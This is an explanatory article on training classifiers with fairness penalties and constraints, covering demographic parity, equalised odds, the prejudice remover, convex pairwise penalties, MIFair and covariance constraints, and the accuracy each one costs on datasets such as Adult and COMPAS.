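# Training Classifiers with Fairness Penalties and Constraints, and What It Costs in Accuracy

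## What it means for a classifier to be accurate and fair

A classifier is a rule that assigns each case to one of a small number of classes. Banks use classifiers to separate loan applicants who will probably repay from those who probably will not, employers use them to screen job applications, and some US courts use them to grade defendants by their risk of reoffending. In machine learning, a computer derives the rule from past records instead of a person writing it. Fairness researchers study how a classifier's decisions and mistakes differ between groups of people, and how to make them more equal. Much of their work concerns how much accuracy a decision maker gives up by requiring more equal treatment.

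### How a classifier learns from records

A bank, for example, might have records of past loans. Each record contains *features*, which are facts known when the customer applied, such as income and existing debt. It also contains a *label*, the outcome the bank wants to predict, which is 1 if the customer repaid and 0 if not. A classifier is a rule that predicts the label from the features, and training searches for the version of that rule that best fits the records.

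Logistic regression is a simple model that shows how this works. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results, together with a constant, into a single sum s. It then converts the sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A sum of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a sum of 2 gives 0.88, and a sum of −2 gives 0.12. This probability is the applicant's *score*.

The weights come from minimising a *loss*, a number that measures how badly the scores fit the labels. For one record, the loss in logistic regression is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. A customer who repaid adds 0.11 to the total if the model scored them at 0.9, but 2.30 if it scored them at 0.1. An optimisation program adjusts the weights to make the total over all the records as small as it can.

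To turn scores into decisions, the bank picks a *threshold*, say 0.5, and approves everyone who scores at or above it. The cases that fall exactly on the threshold form the *decision boundary*. An applicant's distance from this boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other, shows how clear-cut the decision is. If the bank raises the threshold, it rejects more people who would default, but also more people who would repay.

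Accuracy is the share of decisions that match the labels. It can't always reach 100%, because two applicants with identical features can turn out differently. The *Bayes-optimal classifier* is the most accurate classifier possible for someone who knows the data distribution completely. When wrongly approving and wrongly rejecting an applicant count equally, it approves exactly those applicants whose true probability of repaying exceeds one half. Accuracy can be misleading when the labels are wrong. If a bank's staff wrongly marked good customers as bad risks, a classifier that reproduces their judgement will look accurate.

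### Criteria that compare groups

The *sensitive attribute* is the feature, such as sex or race, that defines the groups. Two shares describe each group. Its *base rate* is the share of its members whose label is positive, and its *selection rate* is the share that the classifier labels positive. *Demographic parity* requires equal selection rates across groups. In symbols, with Ŷ for the decision and A for the group:

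P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

Few real classifiers have exactly equal selection rates across groups, so researchers measure how far off they are. *The cost of fairness in classification* (Menon and Williamson, 2017) uses two measures, the difference between the rates and their ratio. The *p%-rule* is based on the ratio and requires the lower rate to be at least p per cent of the higher one.

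The US "80% rule" sets p to 80. Stanford MS&E 125's course text, *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, traces the rule to 1978 federal guidelines on employee selection, which use it as a screening benchmark. Its official standing is now in doubt. In July 2026, the National Law Review noted that the agenda of the EEOC, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, pointed to a rescission of the guidelines taking effect in January 2027. In October, Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that a proposal to rescind them had gone to the White House for review. Researchers use the 80% figure as a convenient yardstick whatever its legal force.

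Demographic parity ignores whether the people selected are qualified, an objection Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) raised in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. A lender could satisfy demographic parity by approving qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, as long as it approved the same percentage of each group. They thought this could happen without ill intent if the lender had little data on one of the groups.

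Their alternative compares people who have the same true outcome. *Equal opportunity* requires equal true positive rates: among applicants who would repay, the same share of each group gets a loan. *Equalised odds* adds equal false positive rates, so that among applicants who would default, the same share of each group gets a loan as well. With Y for the true outcome, equalised odds is the condition

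P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

and equal opportunity is the same condition for y = 1 alone.

COMPAS, a risk score that judges in Broward County, Florida, consulted when setting bail, is a well-known example of a violation of equalised odds. Its positive label, "high risk", is the unwelcome one. Stanford MS&E 125 recomputed the rates for 5,278 defendants, counting a score of 5 or more out of 10 as high risk. Among those who did not reoffend within two years, 42% of Black defendants and 22% of white defendants were labelled high risk. Among those who did reoffend, the rates were 72% for Black defendants and 50% for white defendants.

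*Individual fairness* compares people instead of groups and requires that people who are similar for the task receive similar outputs. Hardt and colleagues remarked that a suitable measure of similarity is difficult to find.

### Two hundred loan applicants

A perfectly accurate classifier can satisfy some group fairness criteria and fail others. Suppose groups A and B each contain 100 loan applicants, of whom 60 in group A and 30 in group B would repay. A perfect classifier approves those 90 people and nobody else. Its true positive rate is 100% and its false positive rate is zero in both groups, so it satisfies equal opportunity and equalised odds. It fails demographic parity because it approves 60% of group A and 30% of group B, a gap of 30 percentage points. The ratio of these selection rates is 50%, well below the threshold set by the 80% rule.

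A lender who wants to narrow the gap has to start making mistakes on purpose. The table gives some of the options.

| Decision rule | Approved in A and B | Selection gap | Ratio | True positive rate in A and B | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve exactly those who would repay | 60 and 30 | 30 points | 50% | 100% and 100% | 100% |
| Also approve 18 people in B who would default | 60 and 48 | 12 points | 80% | 100% and 100% | 91% |
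| Also approve 30 people in B who would default | 60 and 60 | 0 | 100% | 100% and 100% | 85% |
| Refuse 30 people in A who would repay | 30 and 30 | 0 | 100% | 50% and 100% | 85% |

Full demographic parity requires at least 30 errors among the 200 decisions. This is an instance of a general lower bound from the theory of these trade-offs. The last two rows both achieve parity with the same accuracy, but their consequences differ. One gives 30 loans to people who will default, and the other denies loans to half of the good customers in group A.

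The table also assumes that the lender may treat the groups differently. Such a rule is *group-aware*, whereas a *group-blind* rule may not use the sensitive attribute to decide a case. Suppose the lender must be group-blind and has only one feature, a flawless forecast of whether each applicant will repay. It can equalise the selection rates only by approving repayers and defaulters at the same rate, which makes the forecast useless. The best remaining policy is to refuse everyone, which is correct for 110 of the 200 people, an accuracy of 55% instead of 85%. Real lenders have more features, some of which correlate with group membership, so group-blindness usually reduces accuracy by less. But two studies can impose the same criterion on the same data and report very different losses of accuracy because only one let the model use the group.

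### Why deleting the sensitive attribute is not enough

A group-blind model doesn't receive protected attributes such as sex or race as inputs, and US lending law requires credit-scoring models to leave them out. Such a model can still discriminate by sex or race, because other features carry the same information. Where people of different races live in different districts, for example, an address reveals a lot about race. Kamiran and Calders are among the researchers who call this the "redlining effect", after the old practice of drawing red lines on maps around minority neighbourhoods.

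The standard illustration uses the Adult dataset, a set of US census records used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer* (Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues, 2012) takes the figures from *Three naive Bayes approaches for discrimination-free classification* (Calders and Verwer, 2010). About 30% of the men and 11% of the women in the data have high incomes, a gap of 19 percentage points. Calders and Verwer trained naive Bayes, a simple model that treats the features as independent within each class, and the gap in its predictions was 34 points. When they removed sex from the data and retrained the model, the gap was still 28 points.

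A classifier that predicted every label correctly would have had a gap of 0.19, so the excess comes from errors that fell unequally on men and women. Kamishima and colleagues attribute it mainly to the tendency of learning methods to fit simple, general patterns. High-earning women were rare in the data, and a model that discards rare patterns tends to misclassify these women.

Their own experiments on 16,281 of the records suggest that this cannot be the whole explanation. Naive Bayes again widened the gap, to 0.332 with sex included and 0.267 without it. Logistic regression, trained on the same people, produced gaps of 0.189 with sex and 0.184 without it. This almost exactly matched the recorded gap, so some of the widening must be due to naive Bayes itself. The logistic regression results are also stronger evidence against simply deleting sex, because removing it narrowed the gap by only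 0.005 and lowered accuracy from 85.1% to 85.0%. The remaining features could replace sex almost perfectly in predicting income.

Deleting the group column can even appear to widen the gap between groups. In a simulation of 5,000 people, Stanford MS&E 125 compared a logistic regression that used group membership with one that did not. The gap between the groups' average scores was 0.105 in the first model and 0.147 in the second. The course text attributes the increase to the second model's heavier reliance on a proxy for group membership, something like a postcode. But the second model also lacked the variable that represented a person's real ability to repay, so the wider gap cannot be attributed to the missing group column alone.

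### Where to intervene

If deleting a column from the data does not make a classifier fair, the developer has to address fairness directly, before, during or after training.

Some methods change the data before training. Kamiran and Calders resample the records to weaken the link between group and outcome. Others alter some of the labels, or transform the features so that they reveal less about the group. Any learning method can then use the changed data, but Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017) argue in *Fairness Constraints* that this generality makes the loss of accuracy hard to predict, because the changes take no account of how the model will learn.

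*Post-processing* adjusts a trained model's decision thresholds, usually by group, without changing the model itself. Hardt and colleagues showed how to find the best such adjustment for equalised odds, which sometimes requires randomising decisions near a threshold. They also proved that post-processing works as well as intervening earlier if the original score is Bayes-optimal, meaning that it gives each person's true probability of the outcome. However, the decision maker must know each person's group and act on it, which some laws forbid.

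The proof also depends on having the probabilities. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (2017) shows that correcting a model after training can fail if the training aimed only to minimize errors, even if it achieved the minimum. A model that outputs only yes or no doesn't show which cases were close, and a later correction needs that information to determine which decisions to reverse. The paper concludes that fairness has to be part of the learning process itself.

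A developer can impose fairness during training by adding a *fairness penalty*, a term in the loss that grows with unfairness, or by setting a *fairness constraint*, a limit on measured unfairness that the trained model must respect. One attraction is that the sensitive attribute can guide training without being an input to the finished model. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) call methods of this type "disparate learning processes". These methods can produce a group-blind classifier with a smaller gap between groups than just deleting the attribute would give, though whether the classifier is blind in any meaningful sense is disputed.

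### The fairness-accuracy frontier

Training with a fairness penalty or constraint involves a setting that controls how strongly fairness is enforced. Kamishima and colleagues adjust the weight on the penalty, and Zafar and colleagues adjust the limit in the constraint. Each value produces a different classifier with its own accuracy and unfairness. The *fairness-accuracy frontier* is the curve of the best accuracy attainable at each level of unfairness.

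For the 200 loan applicants, with a group-aware lender and unfairness measured by the selection gap, the frontier is a straight line from 100% accuracy at a gap of 30 points to 85% at a gap of zero. Each two-point reduction in the gap lowers accuracy by one point. On real frontiers, accuracy tends to fall more slowly at first. Every outcome in the example is certain, so reversing a correct decision adds a full error. With real scores, the lender can begin with the doubtful cases. Approving someone with a 49% chance of repaying adds only 0.02 expected errors compared with refusing them. As the doubtful cases run out, each further reduction in the gap lowers accuracy by more.

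A classifier in use may not lie on the frontier, so it may be possible to make it fairer without losing accuracy. On the Adult data, switching from naive Bayes to logistic regression, with sex as an input to both, raised accuracy from 82.2% to 85.1% and cut the selection gap from 0.332 to 0.189. An experimenter who started from naive Bayes could therefore report that fairness improved with no loss of accuracy, while one who started from logistic regression and narrowed the gap further would be more likely to report a loss.

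## Adding a fairness penalty to the training loss

A program that trains a classifier with a fairness penalty minimises a sum:

loss + η × penalty

The developer chooses the weight η (eta). Setting η to 0 gives ordinary training. As η grows, training makes the penalty smaller but fits the labels less well. The methods differ mainly in what the penalty measures, which affects how easily a program can find the minimum and whether a small penalty means a small gap in the actual decisions.

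### The prejudice remover

Kamishima and colleagues published their penalty, the prejudice remover, in 2012, and later researchers still build on it. It aims at demographic parity. It uses *mutual information*, which measures how much someone could learn about a person's group from the classifier's output. For an output Y and a sensitive attribute S, it is

I(Y; S) = Σ P(y, s) ln [ P(y, s) / (P(y) P(s)) ]

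where the sum runs over every combination of output and group. If the output is independent of the group, P(y, s) equals P(y) P(s), so every logarithm is zero and so is the total. Otherwise the total is positive. For a yes-or-no decision, independence is the same thing as demographic parity.

In the example of the 200 loan applicants, the perfect classifier approves 60% of group A and 30% of group B, which gives a mutual information of 0.046. Approving 48% of group B instead shrinks the gap by 60%, from 30 points to 12, but shrinks the mutual information by 84%, to 0.007. Mutual information falls roughly with the square of the gap, so the penalty's gradient shrinks as the groups approach parity, and removing the last few points takes a large η.

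The true probabilities are unknown, so Kamishima and colleagues estimate them from the training records. They start with a logistic regression that has a separate set of weights w_s for each group. For a person with features x in group s, the model converts the weighted sum x·w_s into a probability M(1 | x, s) of a positive label, and M(0 | x, s) is the remainder. Next they need P(y | s), the overall probability of output y in group s. An exact calculation would have to cover every possible combination of features. They replace it with the average of M(y | x, s) over the group's training records, and they estimate P(y) by the same average over all records. Because P(y, s) = P(y | s) P(s), the factor P(s) cancels inside the logarithm. The penalty becomes a sum over the training records i:

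R = Σ_i Σ_y M(y | x_i, s_i) ln [ P(y | s_i) / P(y) ]

This is the estimated mutual information multiplied by the number of records. The program then minimises

logistic loss + ηR + (λ/2) × (sum of the squared weights)

The last term is a standard guard against overfitting, which means fitting accidents of the training data. (The paper's final formula omits a minus sign and would reward a bad fit, but its general formula has the sign right.)

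The prejudice remover is group-aware. Because each group has its own weights, the trained classifier needs each person's group as an input, and it can give different scores to a man and a woman whose other features are identical. R does not require separate weights, so the same formula would train a group-blind model if everybody shared one set.

R is also not convex, which causes more trouble. A function is *convex* if its graph is shaped like a single bowl, so a program that keeps moving downhill ends up at the lowest point. The logistic loss is convex, but adding R can create hollows where the program gets stuck before reaching the lowest point. Kamishima and colleagues started the search from ordinary logistic regressions, one for each group, and reported that it still occasionally got stuck.

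### The cost on the Adult data

Kamishima and colleagues tested the method on the 16,281 census records from their earlier comparison, with sex as the sensitive attribute and recorded income as the label. They trained on four fifths of the records and tested on the rest, and did this five times. The last row of the table adds a trivial classifier for comparison.

| Method | Accuracy | Selection gap |
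|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression with sex as a feature | 85.1% | 0.189 |
| Prejudice remover, η = 5 | 84.2% | 0.143 |
| Prejudice remover, η = 15 | 80.1% | 0.050 |
| Prejudice remover, η = 30 | 76.9% | 0.010 |
| Two naive Bayes models | 81.3% | −0.002 |
| Predicting low income for everyone | about 76% | 0 |

The first reductions in the gap lowered accuracy only slightly. Moving from plain logistic regression to η = 5 lost about 0.2 percentage points of accuracy for every point it took off the gap. The loss per point rose to 0.44 between η = 5 and η = 15, and to 0.8 between η = 15 and η = 30.

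At η = 30 the classifier was nearly useless. About 76% of the people in the data had low incomes, so predicting low income for everyone is about 76% accurate and leaves no gap between men and women. The prejudice remover was less than one percentage point more accurate than that. Kamishima and colleagues also divided the information the predictions carried about sex by the information they carried about income. This ratio was 0.21 for plain logistic regression, 0.16 at η = 15 and 0.39 at η = 30, so the strongest penalty removed a larger share of the information about income than of the information about sex.

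The table compares the prejudice remover with Calders and Verwer's two-naive-Bayes method, which fits one naive Bayes model to the men and another to the women, then adjusts the assumed number of high earners in each group in small steps until the gap in the predictions closes. This method was both fairer and more accurate than the prejudice remover at η = 15. The prejudice remover was therefore not on the fairness-accuracy frontier, and part of its loss of accuracy came from the prejudice remover itself rather than from demographic parity.

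### Equal probabilities, unequal decisions

Five years later, Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2017), in *Model-based and actual independence for fairness-aware classification*, identified the main fault in R. R uses the model's predictions only to compute each group's average probability, but the selection rate depends on how many people cross the threshold. Suppose the model gives everyone in group A a probability of 0.4, and in group B gives half the people 0.7 and the other half 0.1. Both averages are 0.4, so R is zero, but with a threshold of 0.5 the classifier selects nobody from group A and half of group B.

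They corrected this by applying the threshold first and calculating the mutual information from the resulting decisions. They tested the correction on a slightly smaller version of the Adult data and on 60,420 Dutch census records, where the label was whether a person worked in a high-income profession. Sex was the sensitive attribute in both. They also tried a post-processing method that trains a logistic regression for each sex and then shifts each group's threshold until the selection rates match.

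| Method | Adult: accuracy | Adult: gap | Dutch: accuracy | Dutch: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression without sex | 86.2% | 0.172 | 81.9% | 0.171 |
| Original prejudice remover | 81.4% | 0.056 | 79.0% | 0.161 |
| Corrected prejudice remover | 82.8% | 0.008 | 71.6% | 0.001 |
| Group thresholds | 84.0% | 0.000 | 77.8% | −0.001 |

On the Adult data, the correction improved both fairness and accuracy. The original version labelled only 5.0% of people as high earners, although 23.5% were, and missed about four fifths of the actual high earners. On the Dutch data, the original version barely changed the gap. The corrected version closed it but lowered accuracy by 10 points, compared with 4 for the group thresholds.

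Optimisation probably explains much of that difference. A thresholded decision jumps from 0 to 1 as the weights change, so the corrected penalty has no useful slope, and Kamishima and colleagues had to use a search method that works without one. Access to the group cannot explain the difference, because all three of the fairer methods were group-aware. The results show that a classifier trained with a penalty can lose far more accuracy than demographic parity itself requires.

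Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *BiMi Sheets*, listed the prejudice remover among the methods still available in AIF360, a well-known fairness toolkit. They could not tell from the online documentation which notion of fairness the method enforces.

### Does it ignore features that depend on the group?

In 2012, Kamishima and colleagues preferred their own method, the prejudice remover, even though a rival method using two naive Bayes models had better results. The rival method raises the scores of everyone in a disadvantaged group equally. They argued that the prejudice remover learns to rely on features unrelated to the group, so it can consider each applicant's own capacity to repay.

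They supported this with an artificial dataset of 20,000 people in two groups. Each person's first feature was a random number ε drawn from a standard normal distribution. The second was ε − 1 in group 0 and ε + 1 in group 1. The label was positive if the two features added up to at least zero. Without a penalty, the model gave both features a weight of about 11.3. With η = 150, the weights were 55.3 and −53.0 in group 0 and 56.1 and −54.1 in group 1. Because the second weight was slightly smaller in size, they concluded that the method pushes the model to ignore the group-dependent feature.

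The weights don't support that reading. A model that ignored the second feature would give it a weight near zero, not one 96% as large as the first. Adding the learned constants, −53.6 and 53.6, gives the whole score:

Group 0: 55.3ε − 53.0(ε − 1) − 53.6 = 2.3ε − 0.6

Group 1: 56.1ε − 54.1(ε + 1) + 53.6 = 2.0ε − 0.5

The large weights almost cancel, and the constants offset the shift between the groups, so the score is positive in both groups when ε exceeds about 0.25. The original labels were positive when ε exceeded 0.5 in group 0 (31% of people) and −0.5 in group 1 (69%). The new rule selects about 40% of each group and agrees with about 81% of the labels. No rule with equal selection rates could agree with more of them here, because any such rule must disagree with at least 19% of the labels, half the original 38-point gap between the groups.

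The solution is an excellent way to reach demographic parity, but it amounts to moving each group's cut-off, which is what the authors had criticised in the rival method. This result was almost inevitable because the two features are identical apart from the group shift. The example doesn't test whether the prejudice remover favours group-independent features when they carry information of their own.

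### Penalties on pairs of people

Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017), in *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression*, avoided the problem of hollows with a family of convex penalties. These compare "cross pairs", each made up of one person i from group 1 and one person j from group 2. The comparison uses w·x, the weighted sum that logistic regression later converts into a probability. With n₁ and n₂ people in the two groups, the *individual* penalty is

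(1 / n₁n₂) Σ d(y_i, y_j) (w·x_i − w·x_j)²

and the *group* penalty is

[ (1 / n₁n₂) Σ d(y_i, y_j) (w·x_i − w·x_j) ]²

The factor d gives more weight to pairs with similar labels. For yes-or-no labels, it is 1 if the labels match and 0 if they differ. For numerical labels, it is e^(−(y_i − y_j)²), which falls smoothly as the difference between the labels grows.

The individual penalty squares the differences before adding them, while the group penalty adds them first. Suppose three applicants all repaid their loans. Group 1 has one applicant, with a sum of 0, and group 2 has two, with sums of −1 and +1. The two pairs across the groups differ by +1 and −1. The individual penalty is (1 + 1) / 2 = 1. The group penalty is ((1 − 1) / 2)² = 0, because the differences cancel.

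A *hybrid* penalty lets differences cancel only among people with the same label. It averages the differences separately over the positive pairs and the negative pairs, squares each average and adds the results. If a pair of repayers differed by +1 and a pair of defaulters by −1, the hybrid penalty would be 1 + 1 = 2, while the group penalty would still be 0. The hybrid penalty comes closest to equalised odds because it is zero when the groups have the same average sum among positives and among negatives.

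Unlike the prejudice remover, these penalties are zero for a perfect predictor even when base rates differ, because such a predictor treats people with the same outcome identically. The individual penalty is very strict, reaching zero only when a model gives everyone with the same label the same score. If two groups contain only repayers, and each group has half its scores at −1 and half at +1, there is no gap between the groups, but half of the cross-group pairs differ by 2, so the penalty is 2. "Individual fairness" here means similar treatment for people with similar outcomes, rather than similar features.

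The penalties are convex, or bowl-shaped, because each one squares a difference that is linear in the weights. The logistic loss is also convex, so the sum is too, and for each η a program can find the true minimum on the training data. But like the original prejudice remover, the penalties equalise scores before any threshold is applied, so they don't guarantee equal rates of decisions.

### The price of fairness on six datasets

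Berk and colleagues used these penalties to compare the cost of fairness across six datasets, taking the recorded labels as the truth.

| Dataset | Records | Outcome to predict | Sensitive attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 32,561 | Income above $50,000 | Sex |
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | Violent crime rate of a community | Race |
| COMPAS | 3,373 | Violent reoffending within two years | Race |
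| Default | 30,000 | Credit card default in Taiwan | Sex |
| Law School | 27,478 | Passing the bar exam | Sex |
| Sentencing | 5,969 | Length of prison sentence | Sex |

They used linear regression for the crime rates and sentence lengths, and logistic regression for the rest. For each penalty, they trained a single group-blind model, using the sensitive attribute only to calculate the penalty, and a group-aware pair of models, one for each group. They varied the penalty's weight from zero upwards and measured the results on held-out data.

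To put the datasets on a common scale, they defined the *Price of Fairness*. Let w* be the model with no fairness penalty. For a number α between 0 and 1,

PoF(α) = (smallest error with unfairness at most α times that of w*) / (error of w*)

If PoF(0.1) is 1.2, for instance, removing nine tenths of the original unfairness raises the error by 20%.

The error in this formula is mean squared error, even for yes-or-no outcomes, rather than the share of wrong decisions. The two can change by very different amounts. If a model lowers the predicted probability of repayment from 0.9 to 0.6 for a customer who repays, the squared error for that customer rises from 0.01 to 0.16, but a lender with a threshold of 0.5 still approves the loan. If the probability falls from 0.51 to 0.49, the squared error hardly changes, but the lender now rejects the loan. The Price of Fairness can't be converted into percentage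 points of accuracy, so these results are not directly comparable with those for the prejudice remover.

The curves varied a great deal across datasets. With the individual penalty, error rose at a roughly constant rate as unfairness fell on Adult, Communities and Crime, Law School and Sentencing. On COMPAS and Default, some unfairness could be removed with almost no increase in error, but past a certain point error rose steeply. On the normalised scale, reducing unfairness raised error only slightly for COMPAS and Sentencing, but steadily more for Communities and Crime and Law School. Individual fairness increased error more than group fairness on most datasets. The authors mainly cautioned against general rules about the trade-off.

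A constant predictor, which gives everyone the same score, has zero penalty under all three definitions. As the weight on the penalty grew, the models moved towards the best constant predictor, so all the curves end there. The same happened to the prejudice remover at η = 30. The Price of Fairness therefore can't exceed the constant predictor's error divided by that of w*. A low Price of Fairness can mean that fairness adds little error, or that the original model was hardly better than a constant. Berk and colleagues acknowledged that linear models perform poorly on some of these datasets, so the second explanation is plausible.

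Separate models for each group brought surprisingly little benefit. In principle they can do no worse than a single model, since the developer could give both groups the same weights. In practice they overfitted more, so the tuning procedure chose stronger regularization for them. On the Law School dataset, separate models achieved group fairness with noticeably less loss of accuracy. On Adult, the single model lost less accuracy when trained for individual fairness. Berk and colleagues suggested that the debate over whether models may use race or sex might matter less than people expect, at least for these datasets and linear models.

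That conclusion probably doesn't extend to demographic parity. In the example of the 200 loan applicants, parity reduced accuracy far more for a group-blind lender than for a group-aware one. Knowing the group is much less necessary when the penalty compares people with the same outcome.

### Other outcomes and other measures of distance

*Fair Generalized Linear Models with a Convex Penalty* (Do, Putzel and colleagues, 2022) extends the convex approach to a wider family of models, which can predict counts and choices among several categories as well as numbers and yes-or-no outcomes. The goal is for every group to receive the same average prediction among people with the same true outcome. For yes-or-no labels, this is equalised odds applied to probabilities instead of decisions.

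The gap between two groups' average probabilities is not a convex function of the weights, so the penalty uses a convex quantity that limits the gap. In logistic regression, if two people's weighted sums differ by t, their probabilities differ by at most t/4. The squared gap therefore can't exceed one sixteenth of the average squared difference in weighted sums across pairs with one person from each group. Reducing that average towards zero also brings the gap towards zero.

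The penalty that provides this guarantee also penalizes harmless variation. The average squared difference equals the squared gap between the group averages plus the variance within each group. The formula Do and colleagues use in training pairs every member of one group with every member of the other, so two identical groups still incur a penalty of twice the variance. Their remark that the penalty vanishes if the groups' features have the same distribution is therefore wrong for this formula. Like Berk's individual penalty, it shrinks all scores towards each other even where no gap exists. It differs from Berk's in averaging separately within each label, which stops pairs with the more common label from dominating.

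In tests on 11 datasets, Do and colleagues found that their group-blind method was generally among the best at reducing disparities while preserving the fit to the labels. They measured both by log-likelihood, so the result again reflects the quality of the predicted probabilities, not the share of correct decisions. Training on the 45,222 records in the Adult dataset took only about 16 seconds.

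Penalties that compare only averages can miss other differences, such as a wider spread of scores in one group. In *Fast Fair Regression via Efficient Approximations of Mutual Information*, Steinberg, Reid and colleagues (2020) address this for models that output a number, such as an insurance premium. They train a small auxiliary classifier to predict a person's group from the score, and penalise the main model when those predictions are good. The auxiliary classifier has a closed-form solution, so the program can recalculate it at every step without a second round of training. To target equalised odds instead of demographic parity, they also give the auxiliary classifier the true outcome, and penalise only how much the score improves on predictions made from the outcome alone.

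Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, compare the two groups' full distributions of predictions, p and q, through the quantity

−log [ (∫pq)² / (∫p² ∫q²) ]

This quantity is zero only when the distributions are identical. They report smaller gaps in selection rates and true positive rates on four tabular datasets and one image dataset, with competitive accuracy. Their theoretical argument is less convincing. They prove that, for bell-shaped distributions, the quantity is never larger than Kullback-Leibler divergence, an older measure of the same kind, and they treat this as an advantage. But the inequality means that making the older measure small also makes theirs small, while making theirs small doesn't guarantee that the older one is small, so the case for the new penalty rests on the experiments.

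### MIFair: one penalty for several criteria

*MIFair* (Monnier, George and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent generalisation of the prejudice remover. It still penalises mutual information, but lets the developer choose what should be independent of the sensitive attribute. Choosing the prediction targets demographic parity, as the 2012 method did. Restricting the penalty to people whose true label is positive targets equal opportunity, and adding a second term for people whose true label is negative targets equalised odds. The developer can also penalise dependence between the attribute and whether the prediction is correct, which targets equal accuracy across groups.

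The sensitive attribute can combine several features, and the label can have more than two values. Monnier and colleagues trained a small neural network on the Adult data, using race, sex and relationship status, each with two values, to form eight groups. As η increased, the largest gaps in selection rates between groups shrank until every pair was within 20 percentage points. This standard is lenient, since plain logistic regression had a gap of 19 points between men and women in the 2012 experiment and would have met it on sex alone, although differences between the eight smaller groups can be larger.

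The method also worked on images. In a task that sorted photographs of faces by hair colour, the strongest penalty cut the mutual information between prediction and group by 96% and lowered accuracy by 9.1%, while weaker penalties lowered accuracy less.

The penalty worked less well for non-white groups, whose small size made their estimated probabilities unreliable. The smallest of the eight groups in the Adult dataset held about 2% of the records, and equal opportunity uses only the quarter of people with a positive label. Training for equal accuracy also widened some gaps in true positive rates.

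Monnier and colleagues compared MIFair with a 2020 method that estimates selection rates with smooth curves, rather than with the original prejudice remover. They used 20 groups defined by race and sex. At three penalty strengths, MIFair reached accuracies of 83.4%, 82.7% and 78.8%, against 76.0%, 67.6% and 60.2% for the 2020 method, which had smaller gaps in selection rates each time. But about 75% of people in the Adult data have low incomes, so predicting low income for everyone would have been more accurate than the 2020 method at the last two strengths and left no gap. This makes the method a weak benchmark, and the comparison gives little evidence of how close MIFair comes to the frontier.

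MIFair still calculates its training penalty from probabilities, a practice that Kamishima and colleagues found inadequate in 2017. The gaps in MIFair's final decisions shrank in these experiments, but the formula alone does not guarantee that they will.

### Choosing the weight

The size of η is a poor predictor of how fair the resulting classifier will be. In the 2017 experiments, the original prejudice remover with η = 30 produced a gap of 0.056 on the Adult data and 0.161 on the Dutch data, even though the two gaps were almost equal without a penalty. To bring all the Adult groups within 20 points of each other, MIFair needed a weight about 80 times as large for equal opportunity as for demographic parity. A developer with a particular target, such as the 80% rule, has to train many models and measure each one. Zafar and colleagues instead build a limit on unfairness into the training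 problem.

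## Training under a fairness constraint

Zafar and colleagues wanted to train a group-blind model using the p%-rule to limit unfairness. The rule was unsuitable for training, so they replaced it with a quantity that a program can handle more easily.

### Replacing the p%-rule with a covariance

Like the corrected prejudice remover, the p%-rule depends on decisions rather than scores, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. The ratio of selection rates usually stays the same when the weights change slightly, and jumps when someone's score crosses the decision boundary. The ratio is also not convex in the weights.

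Zafar and colleagues used a covariance instead, which measures how strongly group membership goes together with the signed distance to the decision boundary. Let z be 0 or 1 depending on a person's group, z̄ the average of z, and d(x) the signed distance for a person with features x. For N people,

covariance = (1/N) Σ (z_i − z̄) d(x_i)

In logistic regression, d(x) is the weighted sum w·x. If a share q of the people belong to group 1, the formula simplifies to

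q(1 − q) × (average distance in group 1 − average distance in group 0)

Limiting the covariance therefore limits the gap between the two groups' average distances. This gap is linear in the weights, so limiting it keeps the training problem convex. The covariance, like demographic parity, does not depend on the labels, whereas Berk's group penalty does.

The developer can't calculate which covariance corresponds to a target such as the 80% rule. Zafar and colleagues observed in their experiments that a smaller covariance went with a higher ratio of selection rates, but they had no formula connecting the two. One obstacle is that halving all the weights and the constant halves the covariance without changing any decisions.

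### Limiting unfairness or limiting loss

The first of their two training programmes looks for the most accurate model under a fairness limit c:

minimise loss(w) subject to −c ≤ covariance ≤ c

The second looks for the fairest model under a limit on the loss. With w* for the weights of the ordinary, unconstrained classifier,

minimise |covariance| subject to loss(w) ≤ (1 + γ) × loss(w*)

Setting γ to 0.05 lets the loss rise by 5%, which is not the same as losing five points of accuracy. Zafar and colleagues designed this version for the "business necessity" defence in US discrimination law, which lets an employer justify some disparity in outcomes if the business needs it. Logistic regression normally has only one set of weights with the lowest loss, so γ = 0 returns the ordinary classifier, although Zafar and colleagues suggested that it gives the greatest fairness available without losing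 accuracy.

They also proposed a version of the second programme that limits the loss for each person separately. A bank could use it to make sure that the fairer classifier still approves everyone the ordinary classifier would have approved.

### How a constraint corresponds to a penalty

A constraint and a penalty are closely related. To solve the first programme, one can fold the constraint into the loss with a *Lagrange multiplier*, a number λ that is at least zero:

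loss(w) + λ (|covariance| − c)

The term λc does not depend on the weights, so minimising this expression over w is the same as minimising the loss plus a fairness penalty of λ times the absolute covariance. Because the problem is convex, every limit c has a λ for which the solution of the constrained problem also minimises the penalised loss. If the ordinary classifier already meets the limit, λ is zero. Otherwise λ is the rate at which the lowest attainable loss rises as the developer tightens the limit. If λ is 3, for example, lowering c by 0.01 raises that loss by about 0.03.

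Conversely, a model that achieves the true minimum of the penalised total for a given penalty weight also solves the constrained problem with the limit set at its unfairness, u. Any model with a lower loss and unfairness of u or less would also have a lower penalised total, so the first model would not have been the minimum.

A penalty sets how much weight unfairness gets in the training objective, while a constraint directly limits how much unfairness is allowed. The same penalty weight can leave different amounts of unfairness on different data, which helps explain why the prejudice remover left such different gaps on the Adult and Dutch data at η = 30. The two approaches are fully equivalent only for convex problems. Without convexity, some constrained solutions may not correspond to any penalty weight.

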